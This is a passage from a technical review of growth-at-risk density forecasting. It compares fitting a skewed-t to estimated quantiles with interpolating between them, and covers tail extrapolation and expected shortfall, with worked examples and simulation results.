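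The skewed-t has four parameters and is fitted to four estimated quantiles, so the fitted curve usually passes through all four exactly. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the true distribution is a skewed-t.

The normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 3 has its 5, 25, 75 and 95 percent quantiles at −2.93, −0.02, 4.02 and 6.93. A second distribution can have the same outer quarters but a different middle half, in which growth is usually either a little above zero or between 3 and 4 percent. Its density is flat within each of the three ranges that make up the middle half.

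| Range of growth | Normal | Rearranged |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.02 | 25% | 25% |
| −0.02 to 1 | 12% | 22.5% |
| 1 to 3 | 26% | 5% |
| 3 to 4.02 | 12% | 22.5% |
| Above 4.02 | 25% | 25% |

The four quantiles are the same for both distributions, so the fit returns the same normal curve. Under this curve, the chance of growth between 1 and 3 percent is 26 percent, but the true chance is 5 percent. The KL divergence of the normal curve from the rearranged density is 0.20, even though the quantile regressions had no error. A user who cares only about the worst 5 percent of outcomes is unaffected, because the two distributions are identical in their outer quarters.

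The fit can also distort the tails. In the economy from the first section, with a recession peak at −2 and an expansion peak at 3, the gap between the lower two of the four quantiles is four times the gap between the upper two, and the outer range is 3.56 times the inner one. The skewed-t that passes through these quantiles has ν just under 2, so its variance is infinite, while the true variance is 5. The fitted 1 percent quantile is about −11, compared with a true value of −3.6. Because the skewed-t has only one peak, it fits the recession peak as an extremely fat lower tail.

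No skewed-t exactly fits symmetric quantiles whose outer range is less than 2.44 times the inner one, because their tails are thinner than a normal's. The equal mixture of normals centred at −0.35 and 4.35 has a ratio of 1.5. Its 25 percent quantile is −0.35, but the closest skewed-t, a normal with standard deviation 2.39, has its 25 percent quantile at 0.39. Here the misfit is a useful warning that the skewed-t has the wrong shape, but estimation error can produce the same pattern.

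### The choice of target distribution

The skewed-t is one of several distributions that can be fitted to the quantiles. A two-piece normal joins the left half of one normal to the right half of another at a common peak, so the two sides can have different spreads. A skew-normal is a skewed-t with infinite ν. The table gives the skewness and kurtosis each family allows.

| Target distribution | Parameters | Skewness | Kurtosis |
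|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Two-piece normal | 3 | −0.995 to 0.995 | 3 to 3.87 |
| Skew-normal | 3 | −0.995 to 0.995 | 3 to 3.87 |
| Skewed-t | 4 | any value | 3 to infinity |

The two-piece normal and the skew-normal have the same limits on skewness and kurtosis because both approach half of a normal distribution as the asymmetry grows. In both, one parameter controls skewness and kurtosis together. A skew-normal with α = −2 has a skewness of −0.45 and a kurtosis of 3.3, and no skew-normal with the same skewness has fatter tails. The skewed-t can vary the two separately and over a wider range. Chahad and colleagues show a forecast density with a skewness of −1.55, which neither three-parameter family can reach.

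Densities with two well-separated peaks often have a kurtosis below 3, which is lower than any of the four families can produce. The equal mixture above has a kurtosis of 1.6.

A more flexible distribution can give a less accurate tail estimate. For the recession-and-expansion economy, the normal distribution fitted by least squares has mean 1.70 and standard deviation 2.09. It misses the four quantiles by 0.4 to 1.2 points, but its 1 percent quantile is −3.2, much closer to the true −3.6 than the skewed-t's −11. The R package *Macroeconomic-at-Risk* can fit either distribution.

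### Matching more than four quantiles

With more quantiles than parameters, the curve can no longer pass through every point, so the remaining distances show how well the family fits.

Adding the rearranged distribution's median to the fit changes nothing, because that median is 2, the same as the normal's. With 19 levels, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, the fitted curve is essentially a normal with standard deviation 3.07. It still puts the chance of growth between 1 and 3 percent at 25.5 percent, barely below the earlier 26, when the true chance is 5 percent. The misfit is now visible, though, because the curve misses the quantiles at levels 0.45 and 0.55 by 0.7 points.

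Mitchell and colleagues found the same in simulations and in US growth data. Matching more quantiles changed the skewed-t forecasts little, and their calibration was similar with 19 quantiles and with four. The original procedure's weakness therefore doesn't come only from using so few quantiles.

With extra quantile levels, the choice of weights also matters if the fitted curve cannot pass through every point. The usual criterion, the unweighted sum of squared distances, treats all the estimated quantiles as equally reliable. But for a normal distribution, the sampling variance of the 5 percent quantile is about 2.5 times that of the 25 percent quantile, so giving the outer quantiles less weight would be more efficient.

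### Unstable tails and infinite moments

The tail parameter ν is the hardest to estimate, because large changes in ν change the quantiles only slightly. The densities in the table are symmetric, with their 25 and 75 percent quantiles at 0 and 4.

| ν | 10% quantile | 5% quantile | 1% quantile | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (normal) | −1.80 | −2.88 | −4.90 | 3 |
| 10 | −1.92 | −3.18 | −5.90 | 4 |
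| 5 | −2.06 | −3.55 | −7.26 | 9 |
| 4 | −2.14 | −3.76 | −8.12 | infinite |
| 3 | −2.28 | −4.15 | −9.87 | infinite |

Moving the 5 percent quantile from −3.55 to −3.76 raises the kurtosis from 9 to infinity. That quantile has a standard error of about 0.5, so sampling noise alone can cause a shift this large. Since the procedure fits each quarter separately, ν can jump from one quarter to the next even when the economy's tail risk hasn't changed.

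Several institutions replace levels 0.05 and 0.95 with 0.10 and 0.90. The 10 percent quantile is more precise than the 5 percent quantile, with a standard error of about 0.4, but it carries less information about the tails. The normal and the Student's t with ν = 4 differ by 0.34 points at the 10 percent quantile, less than one standard error, and by 0.88 points at the 5 percent quantile. They differ by more than 3 points at the 1 percent quantile, which neither set of levels covers.

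Mitchell and colleagues measured the instability in simulations with known distributions and no predictors. They drew samples of 100 observations, fitted the skewed-t to four estimated quantiles and compared its moments with the true ones. Even when the data were normal, the average squared errors in skewness and kurtosis were infinite, so in at least one sample the fitted tails were too fat for these moments to exist. When the data came from a skewed-t with ν = 10, the average squared error in the variance was also infinite. With 1,000 observations, all the errors were finite for normal data, but the kurtosis error was still infinite for the skewed-t.

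These failures affect the far tails more than the bulk of the distribution. For the three single-peaked distributions in the study, the average KL divergence of the fitted skewed-t was only 0.02 to 0.03 with 100 observations and rounded to zero with 1,000. When the true distribution had two peaks, it was about 0.3 at both sample sizes. A fitted skewed-t can therefore be a good density forecast even when its reported skewness and kurtosis are meaningless.

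The code that Adrian and colleagues published partly hid this problem. Mitchell and colleagues found that it evaluates the skewed-t only on a grid from −15 to 10 and replaces integrals with sums over the grid. Any density on a finite range has finite moments, so the reported kurtosis is finite even when the true value is not. When they used the exact formulas on the same US data, the higher moments were far more extreme.

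The range is also lopsided around typical growth rates, which can create skewness. A Student's t with ν = 4, centred at 2 with scale 2, is symmetric and has infinite kurtosis. Cutting it to the range from −15 to 10 and rescaling it to a total probability of one gives a kurtosis of 5.2 and a skewness of −0.46. The skewness is negative because the range extends 17 points below the centre and only 8 above it. A reader of those numbers would infer moderately fat tails and a tilt towards bad outcomes, although the fitted curve has no tilt.

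Users of newer software still have to choose the range. The R package described in *FARS* (Bellocca, Garrón and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the density at 512 points between −10 and 10 by default, but the paper's German inflation example widens the range to between −30 and 30. The package has two algorithms for finding the parameters that minimize the criterion. The default uses the criterion's slope, and the alternative, used in the German example, does not. When the criterion is nearly flat in ν, different algorithms or starting values can stop at different tail parameters, so it is worth checking the results under both algorithms.

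### What institutions use

Despite these problems, the skewed-t is the standard target distribution in policy work. Prasad, Elekdag and colleagues (2019) present the International Monetary Fund's tool, which runs from an Excel spreadsheet, in *Growth at Risk*. IMF staff use it in their regular consultations with member countries and to judge how severe a stress-test scenario should be. Lafarguette and Wang (2020) report in *Density Forecasting*, training slides by the tool's developers, that more than 30 countries use it. Chahad and colleagues used the Eurosystem's toolbox, M@RX, for their euro area work.

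| Tool | Quantile levels matched | Target distribution | Centre of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF tool | 0.10, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 0.90 | Skewed-t | Free, or a mode the user imposes |
| M@RX | 0.10, 0.25, 0.75, 0.90 | Skewed-t | Staff projection, imposed as the mode |
| New York Fed | 0.10, 0.25, 0.75, 0.90 | Skewed-t | Consensus forecast plus predicted error |
| FARS | 0.05, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 0.95 | Skewed-t | Free |

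Lafarguette and Wang list three drawbacks of the parametric fit: it adds a fitting error to the estimation error of the quantiles, it ignores a possible second peak, and its large-sample properties are unclear. In its favour, they say that four parameters summarise the whole distribution and that simply interpolating the quantiles might give a very uneven density. Bellocca and colleagues also defend the skewed-t as a way to smooth over noise in the estimated quantiles, and they call multimodal distributions an "unlikely case". This is an assumption about the economy, and if it is wrong, the smoothing can remove a real second peak.

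Short samples are another reason to use a smooth, heavily constrained curve. Lafarguette and Wang set the strict minimum for the IMF tool at 60 quarterly observations and consider about 100 comfortable. With 60, only about six fall below the 10 percent quantile line, and they contain little information about the detailed shape of the density.

### Re-centring on a staff forecast

A central bank usually wants to centre the density on its own point forecast, which draws on judgement and information outside the quantile regressions. A parametric form makes this easy, because the forecaster can fix one feature of the curve and adjust the rest.

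The New York Fed makes the adjustment before fitting the curve. It estimates the quantile regressions on the past errors of the Blue Chip consensus, an average of professional forecasts, and adds the current consensus forecast to each predicted quantile. This moves all the quantiles by the same amount and leaves the width and asymmetry unchanged. The method assumes that, given the predictors, the errors are independent of the forecasts.

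The IMF tool lets the economist set the peak of the curve by fixing the location parameter, which Lafarguette and Wang define as the mode. The tool then chooses the other three parameters to bring the curve's quantiles as close as possible to the estimated ones. In an example from Prasad and colleagues, a mode of 2.1 percent gives a 5 percent chance of growth below −0.7 percent. With a mode of 4.1 percent, the curve must skew left to stay near the same quantiles, and the chance of growth below 4.1 percent is 75 percent. The economist can read this as a sign that the projection is too optimistic. Lafarguette and Wang warn that a mode far from the unconstrained one will highly distort the whole distribution.

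M@RX starts with simulated draws from the model's density. It then searches for the skewed-t with the smallest KL divergence from those draws, requiring its mode to equal the staff projection and its skewness to equal that of the original density. An older method instead reweights the draws until they meet the chosen conditions. Chahad and colleagues prefer the parametric version because it gives more control over the final shape. In their extreme example, moving the mode from 3 to −1 while keeping the skewness at −1.55 makes the density much wider, which they attribute mainly to the disagreement between the model and the imposed mode.

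The two rules can therefore lead to different descriptions of risk from the same disagreement between the staff forecast and the model. If the staff forecast is much more optimistic, the IMF tool produces more downside skewness, while M@RX keeps the skewness and mainly changes the spread. Readers who treat skewness as the balance of risks should know which rule produced it.

Chahad and colleagues also tested whether re-centring improves forecasts, using more than 1,500 models of euro area inflation evaluated from 2013 to 2022. Among the models that ranked near the top both with and without re-centring, the median gain one quarter ahead was around 5 percent in CRPS and 10 percent in the quantile score at level 0.90. At four and eight quarters, accuracy was broadly the same either way, apart from some gain in CRPS at four quarters. They suggest that large errors in the staff's inflation projections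 after the pandemic may explain part of the weaker results at longer horizons. Re-centring takes the point forecast as given, so the gain depends on the quality of that forecast.

A parametric family also helps when an institution combines several models. For headline inflation, Chahad and colleagues average the quantiles of eight models, giving more weight to those with a lower average CRPS, and assume that the combined density is a skewed-t. Averaging quantiles tends to preserve the shape of the distributions. If one model forecasts a normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 and another forecasts a normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 4, averaging their quantiles with equal weights gives a normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 3. With skewed-t densities that differ in α and ν, the average is only approximately a skewed-t, so assuming a skewed-t adds another small fitting error.

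## Interpolating between the quantiles instead

A forecaster can build the density from the estimated quantiles alone, without a target distribution. The quantiles fix the distribution function only at the grid levels, so infinitely many densities are consistent with them, as *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) notes for neural forecasting models. The forecaster therefore needs a rule for filling in the distribution between levels. Mitchell and colleagues interpolate linearly between neighbouring quantiles.

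### The algorithm

Let a and b be the estimated quantiles at neighbouring levels τ and τ′. For a growth rate y between them, the interpolated distribution function is

F̂(y) = τ + (τ′ − τ)(y − a)/(b − a)

The density is the slope of this line, (τ′ − τ)/(b − a). It is constant within each gap and jumps at each quantile, so the forecast looks like a histogram. On an evenly spaced grid, the bars differ in width but all have the same area.

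The algorithm starts with separate quantile regressions, run at 19 levels from 0.05 to 0.95 in the main simulations. For each forecast, Mitchell and colleagues compute the fitted quantiles and sort them from smallest to largest, which removes any crossing. They choose a total number of draws, N, and take (τ′ − τ)N of them from each gap, spread uniformly between a and b. With N = 20,000, each of the 18 gaps contains 1,000 draws. The other 2,000 come from normal distributions fitted to the two tails, beyond the outermost quantiles. Together, the draws form the density forecast, which the forecaster can use directly or smooth.

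The table applies the rule to the economy from the first section, with a recession peak at −2 and an expansion peak at 3. It uses the true quantiles, so there is no estimation error.

| Levels | Quantiles | Width of the gap | Interpolated density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.10 | −2.67 to −2.00 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | −2.00 to −1.33 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | −1.33 to 0.25 | 1.58 | 0.03 |
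| 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 1.47 | 1.22 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 to 0.30 | 1.47 to 1.85 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

The interpolated density falls from 0.07 to 0.03 and then climbs to 0.13, so it still shows the recession peak. The trough is too shallow because the rule averages the density over the whole gap, while the true density drops to about 0.01. With only the levels 0.05, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.95, the interpolated density would be a flat 0.05 from −2.67 to 1.47 and would not show the recession peak. Dropping the skewed-t therefore helps only if the grid has enough levels.

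In the Bayesian version, Mitchell and colleagues repeat the procedure with N = 100 for each of 10,000 posterior draws of the coefficients and pool the resulting million values. The edges of the gaps differ between posterior draws, so the pooled density has no sharp steps.

### Equal weights

An older method smooths the fitted quantiles with a kernel instead of interpolating between them. Korobilis (2017), in *Quantile regression forecasts of inflation under model uncertainty*, treats the quantiles as an equally weighted sample from the forecast distribution. The kernel replaces each quantile with a small bump, and the density is the average of the bumps. Korobilis (2015), the working-paper version, titled *Quantile forecasts of inflation under model uncertainty*, used 91 levels between 0.05 and 0.95. Boire, Duprey and Ueberfeldt (2021), in *Shaping the Future*, a Bank of Canada study of how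 policy affects the distribution of growth, did much the same with 81 sorted quantiles between 0.10 and 0.90.

Without the kernel, the distribution function is a step function. It stays at τ from a to b and then jumps, so just below b it is too low by the full spacing between levels, which is 0.05 on a 19-level grid.

The method also loses the tails, because no value lies beyond the outermost quantiles. For a normal distribution with standard deviation 3, the 19 quantiles from 0.05 to 0.95 have a standard deviation of only 2.59. The missing tails probably explain much of the error in the Bayesian equal-weights forecasts that Mitchell and colleagues simulated. For a standard normal, 19 equally weighted quantiles would give squared errors of 0.06 in the variance and 0.54 in the kurtosis, and the simulated errors with 1,000 observations were 0.06 and 0.53.

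The kernel puts some of the spread back, but it blurs the shape. In the example, restoring the full variance requires kernel bumps with a standard deviation of 1.5. In the two-peaked economy, bumps of that size would widen each peak from a standard deviation of 1 to 1.8. Boire and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners often choose the bandwidth, the width of the bumps, by rules of thumb. In their simulations, the conditional variance came out slightly too high.

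### The error between two levels

The error from interpolating linearly between two quantiles depends on the width of the gap between them and the slope of the true density f. Suppose the quantiles a and b are exactly right, and let e(y) be the true distribution function minus the straight line joining its values at a and b. Then e is zero at a and b, and its second derivative is f′ because the line has no curvature.

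Now fix a point y inside the gap and define

g(t) = e(t) − e(y) × (t − a)(b − t) / ((y − a)(b − y))

This function is zero at a, at y and at b. Its slope must therefore be zero somewhere between a and y and again somewhere between y and b, so its second derivative is zero at some point ξ in between. The second derivative of (t − a)(b − t) is −2, which gives

e(y) = −½ f′(ξ)(y − a)(b − y)

The product (y − a)(b − y) is largest in the middle of the gap, where it equals (b − a)²/4. Hence

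largest error ≤ (b − a)²/8 × steepest slope of the density

If the density is flat across the gap, the line is exact. If it slopes, halving the gap cuts the bound to a quarter.

For a normal distribution with standard deviation 3, the density's steepest slope is 0.027 in absolute value, one standard deviation from the mean. The quartiles are 4.05 apart, so the bound on the interpolation error between them is 0.055. The quantiles at levels 0.50 and 0.55 are 0.38 apart, so the bound there is about 0.0005.

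The bound can be loose. Between the quartiles, the largest error is 0.007, because the density rises on one side of the median and falls on the other, and the errors mostly cancel. Between the 5 and 25 percent quantiles, where the density rises all the way, the largest error is 0.027, close to the bound of 0.029. If the mean is 2, this largest error occurs at growth of −1.45 percent. The true chance of growth below that rate is 12.5 percent, but the interpolated grid gives 15.2 percent. A forecaster who interpolates between the original four levels would therefore overstate the risk of a moderately bad year by more than a fifth, even with perfect estimates of the quantiles.

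The density converges more slowly than the distribution function because its error shrinks in proportion to the width of the gap between quantiles, rather than the width squared. Between the 5 and 25 percent quantiles, the interpolated density stays at 0.069, while the true density rises from 0.034 to 0.106.

Smoother curves reduce this error. *Forecasting stock return distributions around the globe with quantile neural networks* (2024) uses cubic B-splines, smooth curves made of cubic pieces, and evaluates them at a hundred points between each pair of quantiles. The resulting density has no jumps. But a cubic curve can fall between two points unless the forecaster prevents it, and a falling distribution function implies a negative density. Cubic curves also reproduce estimation errors in the quantiles, just as straight lines do.

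### The cost of more levels

Adding levels shrinks the gaps, and each gap then contains fewer observations. With T observations and a spacing of δ between levels, a gap holds about Tδ of them. For a model with only an intercept, the large-sample covariance of the estimated quantiles gives

relative error of the density in a gap ≈ √( (1 − δ)/(Tδ) )

The table compares this sampling error with the interpolation error for 170 observations from a normal distribution. It uses the gap containing the point one standard deviation below the mean, where the density is steepest. The interpolation error is the relative difference between the flat density and the true density at the edges of the gap.

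| Levels | Spacing | Observations in the gap | Interpolation error | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 34 | about 50% | 15% |
| 9 | 0.10 | 17 | 23% | 23% |
| 19 | 0.05 | 8.5 | 9% | 33% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 1.7 | 2% | 76% |

For this distribution, the two errors balance at about nine levels. A density with several peaks has steeper slopes, which raise the interpolation error and favour a finer grid.

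The sampling error affects the height of the density within a single gap much more than the probability of a wide range. The estimated 25 percent quantile is the same whether the grid has 4 levels or 99, so the chance of growth below zero is about equally precise with both grids. The CRPS compares distribution functions, so a narrow spike in the density hardly changes it. The log score depends on the density at one point, so a fine grid harms it more, and a fine grid can also mislead a reader who is looking for peaks.

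These figures hold only for a model without predictors. Predictor values far from the mean increase the standard errors of a gap and of a single quantile by the same factor. With 19 levels, the standard error of a gap rises from 33 to 106 percent of the gap at three standard deviations from the mean, and roughly one pair of neighbouring lines in six would cross. Sorting the crossed lines can create the kind of false narrow peak described earlier. The shape of an interpolated grid is therefore hardest to read during severe financial stress.

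### The simulations

Mitchell and colleagues tested the methods on samples of 100 and 1,000 observations from five known distributions. These were a standard normal, two skewed-t distributions (one with mild negative skewness, the other with positive skewness and fat tails) and two mixtures of normals that each have standard deviation 0.2. One mixture has two peaks, with a third of the probability around 0 and the rest around 1. The other has three peaks, with a sixth of the probability around 0, a third around 1 and half around 2.

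The regressions contain only an intercept, so the simulations test only the step from quantiles to density, not the effects of curved relationships, quantile crossing or unusual predictor values. The table gives the average KL divergence from the true density. The interpolated grid and the equal-weights method use 19 levels and ordinary quantile regression, while the skewed-t uses the original four levels.

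| True shape | Interpolated, T = 100 | Equal weights, T = 100 | Skewed-t, T = 100 | Interpolated, T = 1,000 | Equal weights, T = 1,000 | Skewed-t, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative skew | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Positive skew, fat tails | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Two peaks | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
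| Three peaks | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

When the true density has one peak, the interpolated grid and the skewed-t are about equally accurate. When it has two peaks and the sample has 100 observations, the KL divergence is 0.03 for the interpolated grid and 0.30 for the skewed-t.

The interpolated grid also beat an ordinary kernel density fitted directly to the observations. A kernel density can have several peaks, but with 100 observations its KL divergence was 0.11 on the two-peaked shape and 0.21 on the three-peaked one.

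Mitchell and colleagues write that the equal-weights methods outperform the skewed-t on both multimodal shapes. In their table, this holds for the Bayesian version, which has a KL divergence of 0.14 on the three-peaked shape against 0.26 for the skewed-t, but not for the version based on ordinary quantile regression, which has 0.36. Equal weights did no worse than interpolation on the three single-peaked shapes with 100 observations, so interpolation has an advantage only for densities with several peaks.

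The interpolated grid's reported losses on small samples look too low for a raw histogram. By the usual large-sample approximation, each estimated parameter adds 1/(2T) to the expected KL divergence, where T is the number of observations. With 100 observations, a histogram built on 19 estimated quantiles should lose about 0.095, but the reported losses are 0.02 to 0.05. With 99 levels the expected loss is about 0.5, and the reported losses are still at most 0.05. The scored densities were probably smoother than the raw histogram, which would be consistent with the paper's suggestion that users could fit a kernel to the draws. A forecaster who scores the unsmoothed density should expect larger losses than the table reports.

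Schröder repeated the exercise for the same five shapes, again interpolating between the quantiles but using a Bayesian estimator that shrinks the coefficients. With 100 observations, the KL divergence was 0.03 on the normal shape, close to the earlier result, but 1.26 on the two-peaked shape. With 500 observations, the divergence on the two-peaked shape was still 0.77.

The likely reason is that the true densities differ. The two-peaked density of Mitchell and colleagues never rises above 1.3, while the vertical axis of Schröder's histogram runs to 7. That height fits peaks with a standard deviation of 0.04 instead of 0.2, which puts them 25 standard deviations apart instead of five. On a 19-level grid, the quantiles at levels 0.30 and 0.35 would then be 0.05 and 0.92, and linear interpolation would spread 5 percent of the probability evenly over the nearly empty range between them. Schröder's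 estimator may also have contributed. Linear interpolation can do badly when peaks are very narrow and far apart, although macroeconomic forecasts are unlikely to have peaks that sharp.

### How many levels to use

Mitchell and colleagues also varied the number of levels. The next table gives KL divergences for the interpolated grid, which they report in the appendix to the working-paper version, beside the 19-level results.

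| True shape | T | 4 levels | 19 levels | 99 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Positive skew, fat tails | 100 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Two peaks | 100 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Three peaks | 100 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Two peaks | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Three peaks | 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Nineteen levels did best overall, but the margin over 99 was never more than 0.02. With 1,000 observations, 99 levels gave more accurate moments. For the negatively skewed shape, the average squared error in the variance was 0.07 with 99 levels and 0.31 with 19. The number of levels matters mainly for interpolation, since extra levels barely change the skewed-t.

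The reported loss of accuracy from using only four quantile levels looks exaggerated. For a normal distribution, straight lines between the four true quantiles, with normal tails, give a KL divergence of only 0.02. With 1,000 observations, estimation error is small, yet the reported divergence is 0.30, and the squared error in the variance is about 1, as large as the true variance. Something beyond the interpolation as described must account for the difference. Four levels are still too few to reveal most extra peaks, but the reported 0.30 is not a reliable estimate of how much accuracy they lose.

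Using too many quantile levels could also create false peaks. To measure this risk, Mitchell and colleagues applied Hartigan's dip test, which rejects the hypothesis of a single peak when the distribution function is too far from every single-peaked one. They ran the test at the 5 percent significance level on 1,000 simulated samples of each size.

| Levels | Normal, T = 50 | Normal, T = 250 | Three peaks, T = 50 | Three peaks, T = 250 |
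|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 23% | 9% | 0% |
| 9 | 13% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| 19 | 12% | 0% | 95% | 97% |
| 99 | 32% | 0% | 99% | 100% |

Each entry is the share of samples in which the test rejected a single peak, so it should be low for the normal distribution and high for the three-peaked one. With 50 observations, 99 levels produced false peaks in about a third of the normal samples, and 19 levels did so in 12 percent. With 250 observations, both rates were zero. The simulations include no sample sizes between 50 and 250, so they don't cover the 170 or so quarters available for US growth. They also have no predictors, so the rates for an actual forecast in a crisis quarter could be much higher.

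The results for nine levels are also odd. If the levels run from 0.10 to 0.90, the true quantiles of the three-peaked shape imply densities of 0.64, 0.26, 0.29 and 0.85 between successive levels from 0.30 to 0.70. The test should easily detect such a deep trough in a large sample, but its rejection rate falls towards zero as the sample grows. As with the KL divergence for four levels, the simulations may understate how well a coarse grid can perform.

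Mitchell and colleagues recommend choosing the number of quantile levels by forecasting performance, and find that intermediate values, such as 19, tend to work best. When they applied the approach to US growth, the forecast densities had several peaks during recessions.

For other samples, the number of observations per gap is a sensible guide to how many levels to use. Nineteen levels leave 8.5 observations in each gap with 170 quarters, but five with 100 quarters and three with 60, the shortest sample that the developers of the International Monetary Fund's tool accept. At 60 quarters the relative error of the density in each gap is 56 percent, and nine levels would reduce it to 39 percent. A coarser grid hides narrow peaks, but a sample that short could not locate them reliably.

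## Forecasting beyond the outermost quantiles

A quantile grid has no regressions beyond its outermost levels, so any forecast of the tails depends on an assumption about their shape. Adding a level at 0.01 would help little, because only one or two of 170 quarters fall below a 1 percent line.

### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall at level π is the average outcome within the worst share π of outcomes:

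SF(π | x) = E[ Y | Y ≤ Q(π | x), x ] = (1/π) ∫ Q(τ | x) dτ, taken over τ from 0 to π

Its upper counterpart, the expected longrise, is the average outcome within the best share π:

LR(π | x) = E[ Y | Y ≥ Q(1 − π | x), x ] = (1/π) ∫ Q(τ | x) dτ, taken over τ from 1 − π to 1

*Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall* (2026), which applies expected shortfall to the G7 economies, distinguishes it from growth-at-risk. Growth-at-risk is the lower quantile itself, which marks where the bad outcomes begin, while expected shortfall measures how bad those outcomes are on average. *Soft-Noncrossing Bayesian Panel Quantile Regression for Measuring Climate Tail Risk* (2026) uses the 5 percent expected shortfall to summarise how climate shocks move the whole lower tail of output growth.

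At π = 0.05, the integral runs over levels 0 to 0.05, the range that a grid starting at 0.05 leaves out.

### Attaching a tail to the grid

The normal tails that Mitchell and colleagues attach to their interpolated grid each pass through two estimated quantiles, the two lowest for the lower tail and the two highest for the upper. If the two lowest levels are 0.05 and 0.10, the result is

SF(0.05) = Q(0.05) − 1.15 × ( Q(0.10) − Q(0.05) )

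They also tried a type 1 extreme-value distribution, whose long tail thins exponentially, and a Student's t. Fatter tails raise the multiplier on the gap, to 1.41 for the minimum form of the extreme-value distribution and 1.79 for a Student's t with four degrees of freedom.

The fitted skewed-t needs no attached tail because it already extends to infinity, but that extension is also an assumption. Using the true quantiles, the table applies each tail to the economy from the first section, with a recession peak at −2 and an expansion peak at 3.

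| Tail | 1% quantile | Expected shortfall at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution | −3.6 | −3.3 |
| Normal, through levels 0.05 and 0.10 | −3.9 | −3.5 |
| Extreme-value, through the same levels | −4.2 | −3.6 |
| Student's t with ν = 4, through the same levels | −4.5 | −3.9 |
| Skewed-t, fitted to the original four levels | −11 | −10 |

The attached tails are all within 0.6 points of the true shortfall because each starts at the 5 percent quantile and takes its spread from the gap between that quantile and the adjacent one. The skewed-t has a much larger error because it fits the recession peak as a fat tail.

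Mitchell and colleagues found that the choice of attached tails hardly mattered in their US growth data. The extreme-value tails gave similar densities and forecast accuracy, and the Student's t changed little except for some extra wiggles far out. This is weak evidence about the tails, since only about one outcome in ten falls beyond the outermost quantiles.

Sampling error in the gap between the two lowest quantiles also affects the attached tail. For 170 quarters of normally distributed growth with standard deviation 3, the gap between the 5 and 10 percent quantiles is 1.09, with a standard error of 0.36. The shortfall then has a standard error of about 0.8, compared with 0.49 for the 5 percent quantile, even though the normal tail is correct. If the two lowest quantile lines nearly meet at some value of the predictors, the attached tail almost disappears, and the forecast shortfall is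 barely below the lowest quantile.

### Extrapolating from less extreme levels

Extreme value theory describes the tails of a distribution, and *Extremal quantile regression* (Chernozhukov, 2005) extends it to regression. The extension assumes that the tail quantiles are linear in the predictors and that the tail has the same extreme-value index, ξ, at every predictor value. A larger ξ means a fatter tail, and for a Student's t with ν degrees of freedom, ξ is 1/ν. Predictors can still shift and stretch the tail, and their effect there can differ from their effect in the centre.

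Extreme-value theory also approximates sampling error better at extreme quantiles, where the usual standard errors are unreliable. Chernozhukov simulated regressions with 500 observations and five coefficients at the 0.025 quantile, where about 12 observations fall below the fitted line. The true distribution of the estimates was asymmetric and thick-tailed. The extreme-value approximation almost matched it, while the normal approximation missed both features.

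Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji (2016), in *Extremal Quantile Regression*, describe how to reach levels too extreme to estimate directly. The forecaster estimates quantiles at a moderate level s and at 2s, estimates ξ from the tail data, and extrapolates to a lower level τ:

Q(τ) = Q(s) − ( (τ/s)^(−ξ) − 1 ) / ( 1 − 2^(−ξ) ) × ( Q(2s) − Q(s) )

In the two-peaked economy, with s = 0.05, the extrapolated 1 percent quantile is −4.2 if ξ is close to zero, −4.8 if ξ is 0.25 and −5.5 if ξ is 0.5. The estimate therefore depends heavily on ξ, which is hard to estimate. Chernozhukov and colleagues used 1,738 daily returns on Citigroup stock to extrapolate from the 5 percent quantile to a loss expected on one day in 10,000. Their bias-corrected estimate of ξ at the 5 percent level was 0.35, with a 90 percent interval from 0.25 to 0.46, or from 4 down to about 2 degrees of freedom.

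Growth data are much scarcer. The same overview suggests a starting level that leaves at least 30 observations per coefficient below the line, though the Citigroup example has only about 12. With 170 quarters and three coefficients, a minimum of 30 would put the starting level at 0.53, above the median. The theory also assumes that extreme events do not cluster in time, but bad quarters cluster in recessions.

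### Why linear quantiles fix the thickness of the tail

Extremal quantile regression assumes that tail thickness is the same for all predictor values. Adrian, Sasaki and Wang prove that a skewed-t with linear tail quantiles must have constant tail thickness, so the two-step procedure's changing estimates of ν conflict with the linear quantiles in its first step.

The proof compares two extreme quantiles, one at a level ten times smaller than the other. Under a skewed-t with ν degrees of freedom, their ratio approaches 10^(1/ν), which is 1.26 for ν = 10 and 2.15 for ν = 3. If ν depends on the predictor, so does the ratio. If the quantiles are linear, each is an intercept plus a slope times the predictor. Far into the tail, either one of these terms dominates or both grow in a fixed proportion. In each case the predictor enters both quantiles as the same factor and cancels from the ratio, so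 ν cannot depend on it.

Suppose ν is 10 when a stress index is 0 and 3 when it is 1. If quantiles are linear in the index, each quantile at an index of 0.5 is the average of the quantiles at 0 and 1. Far enough into the tail, the fatter tail dominates the average, so ν is also 3 at 0.5. At an index of −0.5, the linear quantile is 1.5 times the thin-tailed quantile minus 0.5 times the fat-tailed one. Because the fat-tailed quantile falls faster, this difference would eventually rise as the quantile level falls, which is impossible for a valid quantile function.

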